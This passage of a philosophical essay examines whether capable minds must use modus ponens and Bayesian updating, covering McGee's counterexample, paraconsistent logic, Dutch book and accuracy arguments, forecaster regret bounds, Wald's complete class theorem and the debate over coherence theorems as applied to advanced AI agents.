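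McGee proves that exportation and unrestricted modus ponens are compatible only if "if" is what logicians call the material conditional, which is true whenever its "if" part is false or its "then" part is true. The material conditional "either not A, or B", together with "A", entails "B", so it is a truth of logic that if (either not A, or B) and A, then B. By exportation, if (either not A, or B), then if A then B. Modus ponens then takes us from "either not A, or B" to the ordinary "if A then B", so the ordinary conditional is true whenever the material one is. But then "if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will" would be true simply because Reagan won. McGee thinks that nobody who had seen the polls would accept it on that ground, so English "if" is not the material conditional, and either exportation or modus ponens must have exceptions.

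The main reply to McGee is that "if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will" means different things in different positions. Inside the first premise, people judge it on the supposition that a Republican wins, which excludes Carter. When it stands alone, they drop that supposition and consider Carter again. The conclusion is then a different claim from the "then" part of the premise, so the argument only looks like modus ponens. McGee mentions a version of this idea, in which logicians keep modus ponens without exceptions and translate the first premise with an "and" in place of the second "if". He thinks the choice between changing the logic and changing the translation is sometimes a bit arbitrary.

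Rubin and Lo Guercio (2024), in *Revisiting McGee's Counterexample to Modus Ponens*, also defend the rule, but they trace the puzzle to how people use and interpret the sentences. They argue that part of the trouble is that "a Republican" can mean some Republican or other, or a specific one the speaker has in mind. Someone who has read the polls and says "a Republican will win" may well be thinking of Reagan.

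The reply that the meaning shifts seems convincing, because it explains why each sentence sounds right in its context. But even if McGee is right, people's everyday habit is sound, and logicians have only stated the rule too broadly. He fully accepts modus ponens for conditionals that do not contain other conditionals, and nearly all the conditionals people use are of this kind.

### Understanding a rule one rejects

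Timothy Williamson, like most people who have considered the question, thinks that McGee is wrong about modus ponens. He uses McGee as an example of someone who is wrong about a rule without misunderstanding the word "if". His argument, partly reproduced in the University of Notre Dame course handout *Is anything knowable on the basis of understanding alone?* (2011), begins with the sentence "every vixen is a vixen" and two imagined speakers. Peter rejects the sentence because he thinks "every vixen" implies that there are vixens, and he believes a conspiracy theory that there are no foxes. Stephen holds a theory of vague words that commits him to denying that the sentence is true. Both have odd opinions, but they speak ordinary English and intend "every" in its ordinary sense, so a language lesson would not help them. McGee is a real case of the same kind, a distinguished logician who accepts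 two premises and rejects what follows by modus ponens.

In his exchange with Boghossian, Williamson concludes that people who reject the supposedly essential inferences for a concept can still have the concept, because they understand a word for it. A defender of premise 2 can answer that the premise is about dispositions. A man in handcuffs may still be disposed to hit out, and an expert may still feel inclined to make an inference that she resists on theoretical grounds. Williamson replies that such dispositions are habits, and that an expert who resists for long enough may lose the habit and still understand the word as well as before.

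Boghossian (2020), in *Reply to Williamson on Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori*, examines an expert of this kind, whom he calls Vanna, though her case concerns "and" rather than "if". Because of quantum mechanics, she has come to doubt that "A" always follows from "A and B". At first she can still see why people infer that Mary ate the apple from the fact that Mary ate the apple and the pear, but she thinks the pattern fails in some remote field. Boghossian agrees that she still has the concept, because the inference strikes her as compelling when she considers it by itself. Later she sees nothing compelling in it at all, and supposes that other people make it only because society has trained them to. At that point, Boghossian says, it is no longer clear that she means "and" by "and". Saying this would not insult her, just as it would not insult Einstein to say that "simultaneous"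 expresses a different concept in his theory from the one it used to express.

Williamson responds that Vanna still remembers what it was like to make the inference, expects other people to make it, and can argue fluently with them about it. To her, losing the disposition feels like escaping from a common fallacy. Boghossian thinks these skills distract from the question. If we aren't relying on her theories to conclude that she has the concept, we should be able to tell the same story about someone who has no theories. He asks for an example of a child who learns "and" for the first time, clearly masters it, and never sees any reason to infer "A" from "A and B".

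Paolo Casalegno came closest to supplying one. In his example, a disability prevents Mary from making any inference, but she can look at a scene and correctly report, "The box is red and the book is blue." It is natural to say that she means "and" by "and". Boghossian doubts that she has fully mastered the word, and he points out that the example is hard to extend to "if". One can see a red box and a blue book, but it is unclear what one would have to see to report that if the box is red then the book is blue. Even if Mary does understand "and", she does so because she has another competence with the word, so every competent speaker may still need at least one of several abilities.

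McGee's case refutes the claim that anyone who understands "if" accepts every inference by modus ponens, but not the claim that they tend to make such inferences. His views on nested conditionals would not stop him from inferring that the library closes at noon. Vanna's case is harder, and people's intuitions about it may differ. But she acquired her concept in the ordinary way and relies on her memory of how she used to reason. A creature that had never inferred anything from a conditional would have no such memory, and we would have much less reason to think it had the concept "if".

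### Whether the meaning of "if" could make modus ponens right

Even if premise 2 is true and everyone with the concept "if" is disposed to use modus ponens, the rule might still be a bad one, because people can have concepts that involve bad inferences. French soldiers in the First World War called Germans "boches". To use the word as they did, one had to infer that anyone German was a boche and that any boche was cruel. Learning the word doesn't entitle anyone to think that Germans are cruel. The same is true when the inferences lead to truths. Boghossian invents the word "aqua", whose users infer that any water is aqua and that anything aqua is H₂O. Water is H₂O, but nobody can find that out by coining a word.

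Boghossian's solution is that careful thinkers should introduce such words conditionally. A physicist can define "neutrino" by saying that if anything fits a certain theory, neutrinos do. People who think nothing fits the theory can then still use the word while disagreeing with her. The users of "boche" and "aqua" could have done the same but did not, so they are to blame for the conclusions they draw. Nobody can introduce "if" conditionally, because stating the condition requires "if". We therefore cannot be blamed for having the concept "if" unconditionally, or for the inferences it requires.

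Schechter and Enoch (2006), in *Meaning and Justification*, object that the concept contributes little to this explanation. Some concepts require inferences that nobody is entitled to make, so something else must distinguish them from concepts whose required inferences are legitimate. Boghossian's account does this with principles about blame, such as the principle that nobody is to blame for failing to do the impossible. Those principles are not about concepts, and they would presumably also apply to ways of forming beliefs that have nothing to do with concepts.

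Schechter and Enoch also want an account that covers the other things people rely on without argument, such as memory and inference to the best explanation. It is implausible that having the concept of the past entitles us to trust our memories, since small children and animals trust theirs without it. And someone could have the concept of an explanation without being disposed to believe the best one. It would be odd if the meaning of a word justified using modus ponens while something quite different justified trusting memory.

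Their remaining objection is that people are sometimes at fault for failing to draw a conclusion. If we are merely blameless in using modus ponens, we may use it, but it does not follow that we ever should. Yet a doctor who believes that her patient is allergic to penicillin, and that if he is allergic the drug could kill him, should conclude that the drug could kill him.

Schechter and Enoch do not deny that understanding "if" requires a disposition to use modus ponens. They object to concluding from this that we should use it. Even if Boghossian is right that every mind with conditionals has the disposition, we would still need some other reason to think it a good one.

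But there is a limit to how bad a believer's rules can be. The logician Arthur Prior invented a connective, "tonk", with two rules: from "A" infer "A tonk B", and from "A tonk B" infer "B". Anyone who followed both would infer every statement from any statement. Boghossian thinks nobody could do this, because their behaviour would no longer be recognisable as believing or inferring. This is Davidson's point again. It implies that a believer's reasoning can't fail completely, but not that a believer must follow any particular rule.

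### Contradictions, uncertain premises and second thoughts

Graham Priest's Logic of Paradox, or LP, allows exceptions to modus ponens for an entirely different reason. Consider the sentence "this sentence is not true". If it is true, then it is not true, and if it is not true, then it is true. Priest accepts that it is both true and false. In LP a sentence can therefore be true only, false only, or both, and an argument is valid if the conclusion is at least true (true only, or both) whenever all the premises are. The negation of a sentence that is both is also both. Reading "if A then B" as the material conditional, "either not A, or B", and taking a "B" that is false only, we get:

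| A | B | Not A | Either not A, or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True only | False only | False only | False only |
| Both | False only | Both | Both |
| False only | False only | True only | True only |

In the middle row, "A" and "if A then B" are both at least true, but "B" is only false, so modus ponens is invalid for this conditional.

The table also shows why this seldom matters. If "A" is true only, then "not A" is false only, so "either not A, or B" is at least true only if "B" is. Modus ponens can therefore fail only when "A" is both true and false. In every case, LP guarantees a weaker conclusion, "either B, or A is both true and false". Unless they have a particular reason to suspect a paradox, defenders of LP assume that the situation is consistent and conclude "B". They make this assumption by default, without deducing it, and withdraw it if they later find a problem. So a follower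 of Priest who learns that it is Sunday will expect the library to close at noon, as everybody else does. Some defenders also add a second conditional to the logic, for which modus ponens always holds.

Uncertainty about the premises affects far more reasoning than paradoxes do. Suppose someone's credence that today is Sunday is 0.9, and her credence that the library closes at noon, given that it is Sunday, is also 0.9. Her credence that it closes at noon should then be

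P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) + P(B given not A) × P(not A) = 0.81 + 0.1 × P(B given not A)

The last probability could be anything from 0 to 1, depending on what the library does on other days, so P(B) lies between 0.81 and 0.91. If both premises were certain, P(B) would be 1, so modus ponens for full belief is in this sense a limiting case of a rule about credences.

The loss is small in a single step, but it accumulates. Suppose a chain of reasoning starts from a premise that is certain and has twenty steps, each with a probability of 0.95 given the one before. The last conclusion is guaranteed a probability of only 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. The guarantee falls below one half at the fourteenth step. A mind that applied modus ponens twenty times and treated each conclusion as settled could end up confident of something that is probably false, although every step looked safe.

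This is a problem for the Lockean thesis, the view that believing something is just having a high enough credence in it. If the threshold is 0.85, the woman at the library believes both that it is Sunday and that if it is Sunday the library closes at noon (measuring that belief by the conditional credence). But her credence that the library closes at noon may be only 0.81, so she need not believe it. *From McGee's puzzle to the Lottery Paradox* argues that a slightly modified version of McGee's election story has the same structure as Henry Kyburg's lottery puzzle, in which someone rationally believes of each ticket in a large lottery that it will lose, while knowing that one will win. On the Lockean thesis, then, people can rationally believe the premises of a modus ponens without believing its conclusion. Williamson points out that McGee's original case does not depend on small doubts adding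 up, because his voters are confident of the two premises taken together. With the figures used earlier, they could be 81% sure that both were true.

People who are certain of their premises may still do something other than accept the conclusion. In *Small Steps and Great Leaps in Thought*, Schechter recounts two reasons Gilbert Harman gave for distinguishing what follows from our beliefs from what we should infer. One is that a mind that inferred whatever followed would fill up with useless beliefs. The other is that a valid argument for an incredible conclusion may be a good reason to give up a premise. Suppose you believe that it is Sunday and that if it is Sunday the library closes at noon. You walk past at three and see people reading inside. You should not conclude that the library is closed. You might decide instead that it is not Sunday, or that the library has changed its hours.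 The first of these is modus tollens, the rule that takes one from "if A then B" and "not B" to "not A". Logic shows only that "A", "if A then B" and "not B" cannot all be true, so you need other evidence to decide which to give up.

For this reason philosophers often state modus ponens, as a rule for changing one's beliefs, in a guarded form. In *Knowledge of Validity*, Dogramaci (2010) states it as a permission to infer "B" if one believes "A" and "if A then B" and has no reason to disbelieve "B". Schechter and Enoch discuss a more cautious rule, which forbids believing "A" and "if A then B" while rejecting "B". This rule is too weak to replace modus ponens, though a defender of the argument from meaning might claim that understanding "if" requires only this. Carroll's Tortoise obeys the rule, because he never rejects the conclusion about the triangle but just does not accept it. A thinker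 with an ordinary grasp of "if" must also treat the premises as a reason to believe the conclusion, at least when the question comes up and nothing counts against the conclusion.

### Reaching the same conclusions by other steps

Someone could reason well about conditionals without having modus ponens as a basic rule, by listing possibilities and ruling them out. For "A" and "B" there are four possibilities: both true, only "A" true, only "B" true, and neither true. When she learns "if A then B" (as a material conditional), she crosses out the case where only "A" is true. When she learns "A", she crosses out the two cases where "A" is false. "B" is true in the one remaining case, so she comes to believe "B" without ever stepping directly from a conditional and its "if" part to its "then" part.

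Logicians have the same freedom when they design formal systems. Some systems have modus ponens as their only rule of inference, while others prove "B" by assuming "not B" and deriving a contradiction. Schechter points out that one could take "and" and "not" as basic, or "if" and "not", or a single connective meaning "not both", which can define all the rest. But changing the vocabulary does not always remove modus ponens. Jean Nicod built a system on "not both" whose only rule of inference is a generalised form of modus ponens in a different notation.

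The woman who crosses out possibilities has the habit of modus ponens, because she reliably goes from believing "A" and "if A then B" to believing "B". But she lacks modus ponens as a basic rule, since she reaches "B" by other operations. So two minds can share the habit without sharing any basic rule, and observing which conclusions they draw from their conditionals may not reveal the difference.

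A mind could also reason in much larger steps than we do. Schechter imagines aliens who are puzzled by the length of Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, because their own proof has four lines. They go directly from "x, y, z and n are positive whole numbers and n is greater than 2" to "xⁿ + yⁿ is not equal to zⁿ", with no calculation, as easily as we use modus ponens. Told that the numbers are 13, 16, 17 and 5, they see at once that 13⁵ + 16⁵ is not equal to 17⁵, although the sum is 1,419,869 and 17⁵ is 1,419,857, a difference of only 12.

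Schechter asks why we are justified in using modus ponens as a basic rule while the aliens are not justified in using theirs, although neither rule ever leads from truth to falsehood. His answer is that thinkers need something like modus ponens for projects they are rationally required to pursue, such as explaining the world, predicting events and deciding what to do, whereas the aliens' rule is only a shortcut. He admits that usefulness alone does not single out modus ponens. A thinker who used it on every subject except narwhals would do almost as well, and Schechter has to exclude her rule on the ground that the exception is arbitrary. He also accepts that several sets of basic rules could serve equally well, and that thinkers would be justified in using any of them.

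These aliens use all of our rules as well as their own. In a variant that Schechter mentions in a note, they do not use modus ponens. They infer "B" only from "A", "if A then B" and the further belief that their Fermat rule never leads from truth to falsehood. They can easily establish that belief, so they reach every conclusion that modus ponens would have given them. From their point of view, we skip a step when we infer "B" from "A" and "if A then B" alone.

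We can even imagine a mind that does nearly everything in large steps. Schechter's example is a rule that goes from a large collection of experimental data to a scientific theory in one step. He thinks nobody would be justified in using it as a basic rule, even if careful reflection would eventually support the same theory. But a mind with enough reliable rules of that sort would be extremely capable, judged by its results, and it might form no conditional beliefs on the way from the data to the theory. It would still have beliefs about both, and its theories would fit its evidence, so an interpreter could still make sense of it.

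Having beliefs requires some sound inferences, but no one has shown that it requires modus ponens. A mind that believes "if A then B" and comes to believe "A" must generally treat this as a reason either to believe "B" or to reconsider one of those two beliefs, because otherwise nothing would make the first belief a conditional one. It can meet this requirement by ruling out possibilities or by some other indirect method, and it can make exceptions for nested conditionals, paradoxes and doubtful premises. A mind without conditional beliefs would not have to meet the requirement, though it might be unable to plan for situations it had never encountered.

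## Whether success requires Bayesian updating

The gynaecologists who misjudged what a positive test meant still had beliefs about their patients, so a mind can have beliefs without following Bayes' rule. Anyone who thinks capable minds must follow the rule has to show that departing from it leaves them worse off. Several theorems seem to show this, measuring the loss in money, accuracy, or prediction errors, but each makes assumptions that a capable mind might not satisfy.

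### A bettor who loses either way

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 in E and 0.8 in H given E. Under Bayes' rule, it should move to 0.8 in H on learning E, but it plans to move to 0.6. Suppose also that it will buy or sell any bet at a price it considers fair. With a credence of 0.8 in H, for example, it will pay 0.8 for a bet that pays 1 if H is true.

An opponent who knows the agent's plan sells the agent two bets. The first costs 0.8 and pays 1 if H is true, with a full refund if E is false. The second costs 0.1 and pays 0.2 if E is true. Both look fair to the agent. If E turns out to be true, the agent's credence in H moves to 0.6, and the opponent buys back the first bet for 0.6, which again looks fair to the agent.

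| | E is true | E is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on H, bought at 0.8 | Sold back at 0.6: −0.2 | Refunded: 0 |
| Side bet on E | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Total | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The agent loses 0.1 regardless of whether E or H is true. In general, the loss is the credence in E multiplied by the gap between the two credences in H, here 0.5 × 0.2. If the agent had planned to move above 0.8, the opponent would have taken the other side of every bet. According to *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency*, Paul Teller published the first version of this strategy in 1973 and credited it to David Lewis.

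A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. An older Dutch book argument, which goes back to Frank Ramsey, is about credences held at one time. Someone with a credence of 0.6 that it will rain and 0.6 that it won't would pay 1.2 for a pair of bets that together pay exactly 1. An agent whose credences are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability, is safe from such books, at least if the number of bets is finite. Brian Skyrms showed that an agent who also updates by Bayes' rule is safe from Lewis's strategy.

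The obvious reply is that the agent can refuse to bet. It might also meet an opponent who offers it the other side of each bet, in which case it gains 0.1 whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* credits Alan Hájek with this second point and with an answer to it, which is to consider agents who accept any bet that looks fair or better. Coherent agents can then also win for certain if someone offers them a bet that always pays, so incoherence carries a special risk but no special advantage.

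The opponent must also know the plan. Bas van Fraassen pointed out that no such strategy works against an agent that has no plan and simply finds, on learning E, that its credence in H is 0.6, because the opponent would not have known beforehand whether to buy or sell the bet on H. So the argument counts against adopting a different rule in advance, but not against every departure from Bayes' rule. An agent that repeatedly departs from the rule in the same way is less well protected, because others can learn its habits by watching it.

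Exposure to a sure loss does not always mean that an agent should think differently. David Christensen imagines a man who has just taken a drug that will convince him, an hour from now, that he can fly. An opponent could use a strategy much like Lewis's to profit from the difference between the man's present and future opinions. The man could protect himself by deciding now that, if he comes to believe he can fly, he probably can. But that would be a silly thing to believe, so he does better to stay exposed and refuse the bets.

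The argument is more convincing as evidence of a conflict in the agent's valuations than as a warning about bookmakers. The agent values a bet on H given E at 0.8, but plans to value the same bet at 0.6 once E is known. By its own standards, at least one of these prices is wrong. But a mind can have many such conflicts and still cure diseases, particularly if the gaps between the prices are small and nobody is trying to exploit them.

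### Accuracy by the agent's own lights

An agent that never bets still has a reason to want its credences close to the truth. A common way to measure the distance is the Brier score, the square of the gap between a credence and 1 if the proposition is true, or 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. Suppose the agent above considers, before it knows whether E is true, what credence q it should have in H after learning E. Given E, it thinks H is 80% likely, so it expects a penalty of

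0.8(1 − q)² + 0.2q² = 0.16 + (q − 0.8)²

If Bayes' rule gives an agent a new credence of 0.8, its expected squared-error penalty is smallest, at 0.16, when it adopts that value. Moving to 0.6 instead raises the expected penalty to 0.20. *Justifying conditionalisation* (Greaves and Wallace, 2006) proves more generally that an agent with coherent credences expects to be most accurate if it plans to update by Bayes' rule.

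The theorem holds for any measure of accuracy that is strictly proper, which means that someone with coherent credences always expects them to be more accurate than any alternative. The Brier score is strictly proper, but the plain distance between credence and truth is not. If the evidence makes H 80% likely, the expected penalty under plain distance for having credence q in H is 0.8(1 − q) + 0.2q, or 0.8 − 0.6q. This is lowest when q = 1, so the agent would do best to become certain of H. That is a good reason to reject plain distance, but it also shows that the theorem's conclusion depends heavily on the choice of measure.

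*An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization* (Pettigrew and Briggs, 2018) describes a similar result about practical success. Peter Brown proved in 1976 that, whatever choice an agent will face after the evidence comes in, planning to update by Bayes' rule maximises the value it expects to get. Suppose that after learning E our agent will be offered a bet on H for 0.7. It would buy the bet with a credence of 0.8 and decline with a credence of 0.6. By its present credences, declining gives up an expected profit of 0.1. Brown's argument needs no cunning opponent, only a decision that depends on whether the agent's credence is 0.6 or 0.8. If the price were 0.5 or 0.9, the agent would make the same choice with either credence and would lose nothing by departing from Bayes' rule.

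Both proofs evaluate the plan by the agent's own credences, which may be badly wrong. Suppose that H turns out true in only 60% of the cases where E does. Then an agent that follows the rule and moves to 0.8 incurs an average penalty of 0.28, while one that breaks it and moves to 0.6 incurs 0.24. The theorem shows that an agent who plans to break the rule must expect to be less accurate as a result, not that Bayesians are more accurate than other people. Pettigrew and Briggs ask why the credences an agent happens to start with should dictate the plan.

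Their own argument does not rely on any particular starting point. They add the penalties for an agent's earlier credences to the penalties for its plan. They prove that if the plan does not follow Bayes' rule, some other combination of credences and plan is more accurate however the world turns out. In the example, the three credences that count are the credence in E, the credence in "E and H", and, if E is true, the later credence in H. The agent's values are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6. An agent with the values 0.535, 0.348 and 0.65 is more accurate in every case, and it follows Bayes' rule, since 0.348 divided by 0.535 is about 0.65.

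| What is true | Penalty for 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 | Penalty for 0.535, 0.348 and 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| E and H | 0.770 | 0.764 |
| E but not H | 0.770 | 0.760 |
| Not E | 0.410 | 0.407 |

The second agent does better in every case, so the first could know that it was giving up accuracy even if it knew nothing about E or H. But the second agent moves to 0.65 on learning E, not to 0.8. The argument is against combining a conditional credence of 0.8 with a plan to move to 0.6, and an agent can fix that by changing either one. Pettigrew and Briggs accept this, and give the example of someone who buys cinema tickets in the morning, changes their mind, and sells them to a friend at a small loss in the afternoon. Never buying the tickets would have saved money, but it isn't irrational to change one's mind.

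Nielsen (2021), in *Accuracy-Dominance and Conditionalization*, found a mistake in the other half of their theorem, which says that nothing beats a coherent agent who plans to follow Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule doesn't specify how to respond to evidence to which the agent gives a credence of 0, so an agent who learns that the first of three possibilities is true could plan to become certain of the second. This plan would obey the rule, but a more sensible plan would be more accurate if the first possibility were true, and equally accurate otherwise. Nielsen repairs the theorem by requiring agents to become certain of whatever they learn. This requirement is easy to accept, and the main conclusion still holds.

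A more serious limitation, which Gallow points out in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, is that the sure-loss theorems require the things an agent might learn to exclude one another. Without this assumption, agents who break Bayes' rule can also avoid sure loss. In the Monty Hall puzzle, for example, a prize is behind one of three doors, and you pick door 1. The host, who knows where the prize is, must open one of the other doors and reveal that it is empty, choosing at random if both are. He opens door 3. If you update on "the prize is not behind door 3", your credence in door 1 rises from a third to a half, but it should stay at a third. This update goes wrong because you might instead have learned "the prize is not behind door 2", and both statements are true if the prize is behind door 1. You get the right answer by updating on the fact that the host opened door 3, since he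 could not also have opened door 2.

Michael Rescorla noticed that the standard arguments also assume that whatever an agent becomes certain of is true. A mind with faulty senses regularly becomes certain of things that are false. Pettigrew (2020) offers versions of both the betting argument and the accuracy argument that do not make this assumption.

### Keeping up with the best predictor

A different kind of theorem compares an agent's results with those of other predictors, regardless of what anyone believes. Suppose N weather forecasters each announce a probability of rain every morning and are scored by logarithmic loss. A forecaster's loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Someone who gave the actual outcome a probability of 0.9 loses about 0.11, and someone who gave it 0.1 loses about 2.3. An agent that knows nothing about weather wants to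 do nearly as well as whichever forecaster turns out best. Its regret is the amount by which its loss exceeds the best forecaster's.

One solution is a Bayesian mixture. The agent starts with a weight of 1/N for each forecaster and announces the weighted average of their probabilities. After each day, it multiplies each forecaster's weight by the probability that forecaster gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule applied to the hypotheses "forecaster 1 is right", "forecaster 2 is right" and so on.

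For instance, suppose one forecaster always gives rain a probability of 0.9, another always gives it 0.5, and it rains two days in a row. If the mixture starts with equal weights on the two forecasters, its forecast for the first day is 0.7. After it rains, the first forecaster's weight rises to about 0.64, so the mixture's forecast for the second day is about 0.757. The mixture's joint probability for the two wet days is therefore 0.7 × 0.757, or 0.53, which is exactly the average of the two forecasters' joint probabilities, 0.81 and 0.25.

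The same thing happens with any number of forecasters and any sequence of weather. Write Pᵢ for the probability that forecaster i gave to the whole sequence, found by multiplying the daily probabilities, and M for the probability that the mixture gave to it. Then

M = (P₁ + P₂ + … + P_N) / N ≥ P_best / N

because the sum includes the best forecaster's term and none of the others is negative. Taking minus the logarithm of both ends gives

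loss of the mixture ≤ loss of the best forecaster + ln N

With 1,000 forecasters, the mixture never falls behind the best one by more than 6.9 in total, which averages less than 0.0007 a day over 10,000 days. If the agent trusts some forecasters more than others at the start, the bound changes from ln N to the logarithm of 1 divided by the best forecaster's initial weight. The harm from a poor prior is therefore limited too, as long as no weight is 0.

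This is a much better argument for updating than the threat of a clever bookmaker, because it does not assume that the weather is random, that any of the forecasters is right, or that anyone is out to exploit the agent. But the guarantee is only relative to the forecasters, so if all 1,000 are hopeless, the mixture may be too.

The theorem shows that updating is sufficient for low regret, but not whether it is necessary. In one special case, it nearly is. Suppose each of the 1,000 forecasters is certain of a different sequence of weather. The probabilities that an agent gives to those sequences add up to at most 1, so at least one sequence gets no more than 1/1,000. If that sequence occurs, the agent loses at least 6.9 while the best forecaster loses nothing. To guarantee a regret of no more than 6.9, the agent must give each sequence exactly 1/1,000, as the Bayesian mixture does. If a regret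 of up to 7.6 is acceptable, the agent need only give each sequence 1/2,000 and can distribute the other half of its probability in any way.

An agent can also break Bayes' rule systematically and still have a good performance guarantee. It could underreact to all evidence by taking the square root of each forecaster's probability before multiplying that forecaster's weight by it. In the cancer screening example, where a positive result should multiply the odds by ten, this agent would multiply them by only about 3.2. Yet its regret in the forecasting task never exceeds 2 ln N, which is about 13.8 for 1,000 forecasters, or an average of 0.0014 a day over 10,000 days. The proof is nearly the same as before, but also uses the fact that the square root of an average is never less than the average of the square roots.

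Some successful methods look even less like updating. Consider tasks where an agent picks one of N advisers each round and loses between 0 and 1 by following the advice. An algorithm called "follow the perturbed leader" keeps a running score for each adviser, adds a random amount to every score, and follows the adviser with the best result. With noise of the right size, its expected regret (its expected total loss minus that of the best single adviser) over T rounds is at most a constant multiple of √(T ln N) for any sequence of losses fixed in advance. Algorithms that weight the advisers in a more Bayesian way have bounds of the same order for these tasks. All these methods come to rely more on advisers who have done well. A capable predictor probably needs that habit in some form, but it does not need to get the size of each change in reliance exactly right.

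### Wald's theorem

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald asked which rules for acting on evidence are worth considering at all. A rule is inadmissible if some other rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. Take the screening test again, with its 90% detection rate and 9% false alarm rate. Suppose that failing to recall a woman with cancer costs 20 and recalling a healthy woman costs 1. A clinic could follow any of four simple rules, with these average costs:

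| Rule | Cost if she has cancer | Cost if she does not |
|---|---|---|
| Recall everyone | 0 | 1 |
| Recall those who test positive | 2 | 0.09 |
| Recall those who test negative | 18 | 0.91 |
| Recall no one | 20 | 0 |

Recalling those who test negative is inadmissible, because recalling those who test positive has a lower average loss in both columns. The other three rules are admissible, and each is the best choice for a Bayesian with some prior. Recalling no one has the lowest average loss if the prior probability of cancer is below about 0.5%, and recalling everyone does if it is above about 31%. In between, the best rule is to recall those who test positive.

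Wald proved a general result that explains this, now called the complete class theorem. *There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a version in which a policy for acting on observations is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some prior that gives every state a positive probability. (Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.) One can see why by plotting each rule as a point, with its loss in one state on the horizontal axis and its loss in the other on the vertical. If the clinic may also choose between rules at random, the available points fill a region with no dents. An undominated rule lies on the lower left edge, where one can draw a straight line that touches the region without cutting into it, and the slope of the line gives the prior.

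The "if and only if" holds when there are finitely many states, observations and actions, the agent may randomise, and the costs are fixed numbers that it can compare. With infinitely many states, the theorem needs further conditions, and some admissible rules are limits of Bayesian rules without being Bayesian themselves. The theorem also assumes that the agent has settled preferences over all the options.

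Even where the theorem applies, an admissible rule can be bad, and an inadmissible one can do better. Recalling no one is admissible, but it would be a terrible policy in a population where cancer is common. Suppose a clinic instead recalls women who test positive, but reads 1% of the results backwards. Its rule is inadmissible, because reading every result correctly would do better both for women with cancer and for women without it. Yet where 1% of women have cancer, the clinic's average loss is about 0.12 per woman, compared with 0.20 for recalling no one, which is what a Bayesian who updated perfectly would do if their prior greatly underestimated the cancer rate.

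The theorem also doesn't require anyone in the clinic to have a prior. A receptionist could follow a card that reads "recall if positive". The test results would then change nobody's credence, even though an observer could describe the clinic as a Bayesian whose prior lies between 0.5% and 31%.

### The dispute over coherence theorems

For about fifteen years people concerned with the risks of AI have used results like these to predict how advanced systems will behave. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

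1. Theorems show that an agent is liable to choose strategies that are worse by its own standards than others it could have chosen, unless one can describe it as maximising expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not choose such strategies.
3. So one will be able to describe them as maximising expected utility.

*There are no coherence theorems* argues against premise 1 by examining the theorems cited for it. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that one can describe an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, but their theorem does not cover what happens to agents that violate them. The sure-loss theorems do concern losses, but they restrict only credences, not preferences. Wald's theorem comes closest, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, which is part of what needs proving.

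An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Suppose you have to choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, and you prefer neither. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer the egg. If you still prefer neither with the dollar added, you have what the post calls a preferential gap, and your preferences are incomplete.

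There is an argument that gaps in your preferences are dangerous. Suppose you have the egg and a dollar. You have no preference between that and the album, so you might swap. You also have no preference between the album and the egg alone, so you might swap again and end up with the egg but without the dollar. The post replies that your preferences don't force you to make both swaps. You could follow a policy of never choosing an option you like less than one you have already turned down. If you know which trades are coming, can think ahead, and have transitive preferences (if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer A to C), this policy protects you from every trap of this kind and never makes you act against a preference.

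Defenders of coherence arguments answer that the post defines "coherence theorem" so narrowly that nothing could qualify. Some theorems do show that agents who avoid certain kinds of self-defeating behaviour must be consistent in certain ways. The defenders add that someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can be charged a penny for each swap, and that traders can also exploit gaps in preferences. Together, they argue, these points establish the preferences Wald's theorem needs. But they don't rule out the post's protective policy, since an agent that would rather not be exploited has a reason not to trade.

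Their best point is that the longer an agent follows the policy, the more it will look to an observer like an agent with complete preferences. After swapping the egg and dollar for the album, it refuses the egg alone, just as it would if it valued the album and the egg with the dollar equally, and the egg alone less. But a second agent with the same preferences that began with the album might accept the egg alone, because it has never turned down anything better than the egg. The resemblance therefore depends on the agent's history, and someone predicting what it will do in a new situation could still be wrong.

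*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) defends the more modest conclusion in its title, and such a force can be outweighed. An agent that notices it is giving up things it wants for nothing has some reason to fix the cause, and competition may remove the inconsistency if the agent doesn't, though fixing it can take more resources than it wastes. This seems the right way to use these theorems. The post is correct that no theorem shows that a capable agent must maximise expected utility, and its critics are correct that an inconsistency is unlikely to last if it keeps depriving an agent of things it wants.

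The dispute is mostly about preferences, but preferential gaps also weaken the case for Bayesian updating. Suppose an agent will buy a bet on H given E for 0.7 or less and sell it for 0.9 or more, with no preference in between. After learning E, it will buy at 0.5 or less and sell at 0.7 or more. The middle of its range has moved from 0.8 to 0.6, as in the sure-loss case, but the best an opponent can do now is sell it the bet at 0.7 and buy it back at the same price, which gains nothing. The gap that protects the agent can also make it miss good bets. Before learning E, it may turn down the bet at 0.75, which a Bayesian with a credence of 0.8 would expect to profit from.

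### Whether every way of updating is Bayesian under some description

The examples so far specified what an agent learned and how likely it thought the evidence was, so it was clear when the agent broke Bayes' rule. Outside such examples, this is often unclear. In *Inertial Updating with General Information*, Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2026) study people who receive information without knowing what process produced it. Suppose a patient hears that 80% of similar patients responded to a treatment. If she has never considered how likely she was to hear such a report, Bayes' rule does not determine her new credences. They propose that, among the credences that fit the report, she adopt those closest to her old ones. If she began with 0.5 for no improvement, 0.3 for partial recovery and 0.2 for complete recovery, then on many ways of measuring closeness she should move to 0.2, 0.48 and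 0.32, which keeps the ratio of partial to complete recovery the same.

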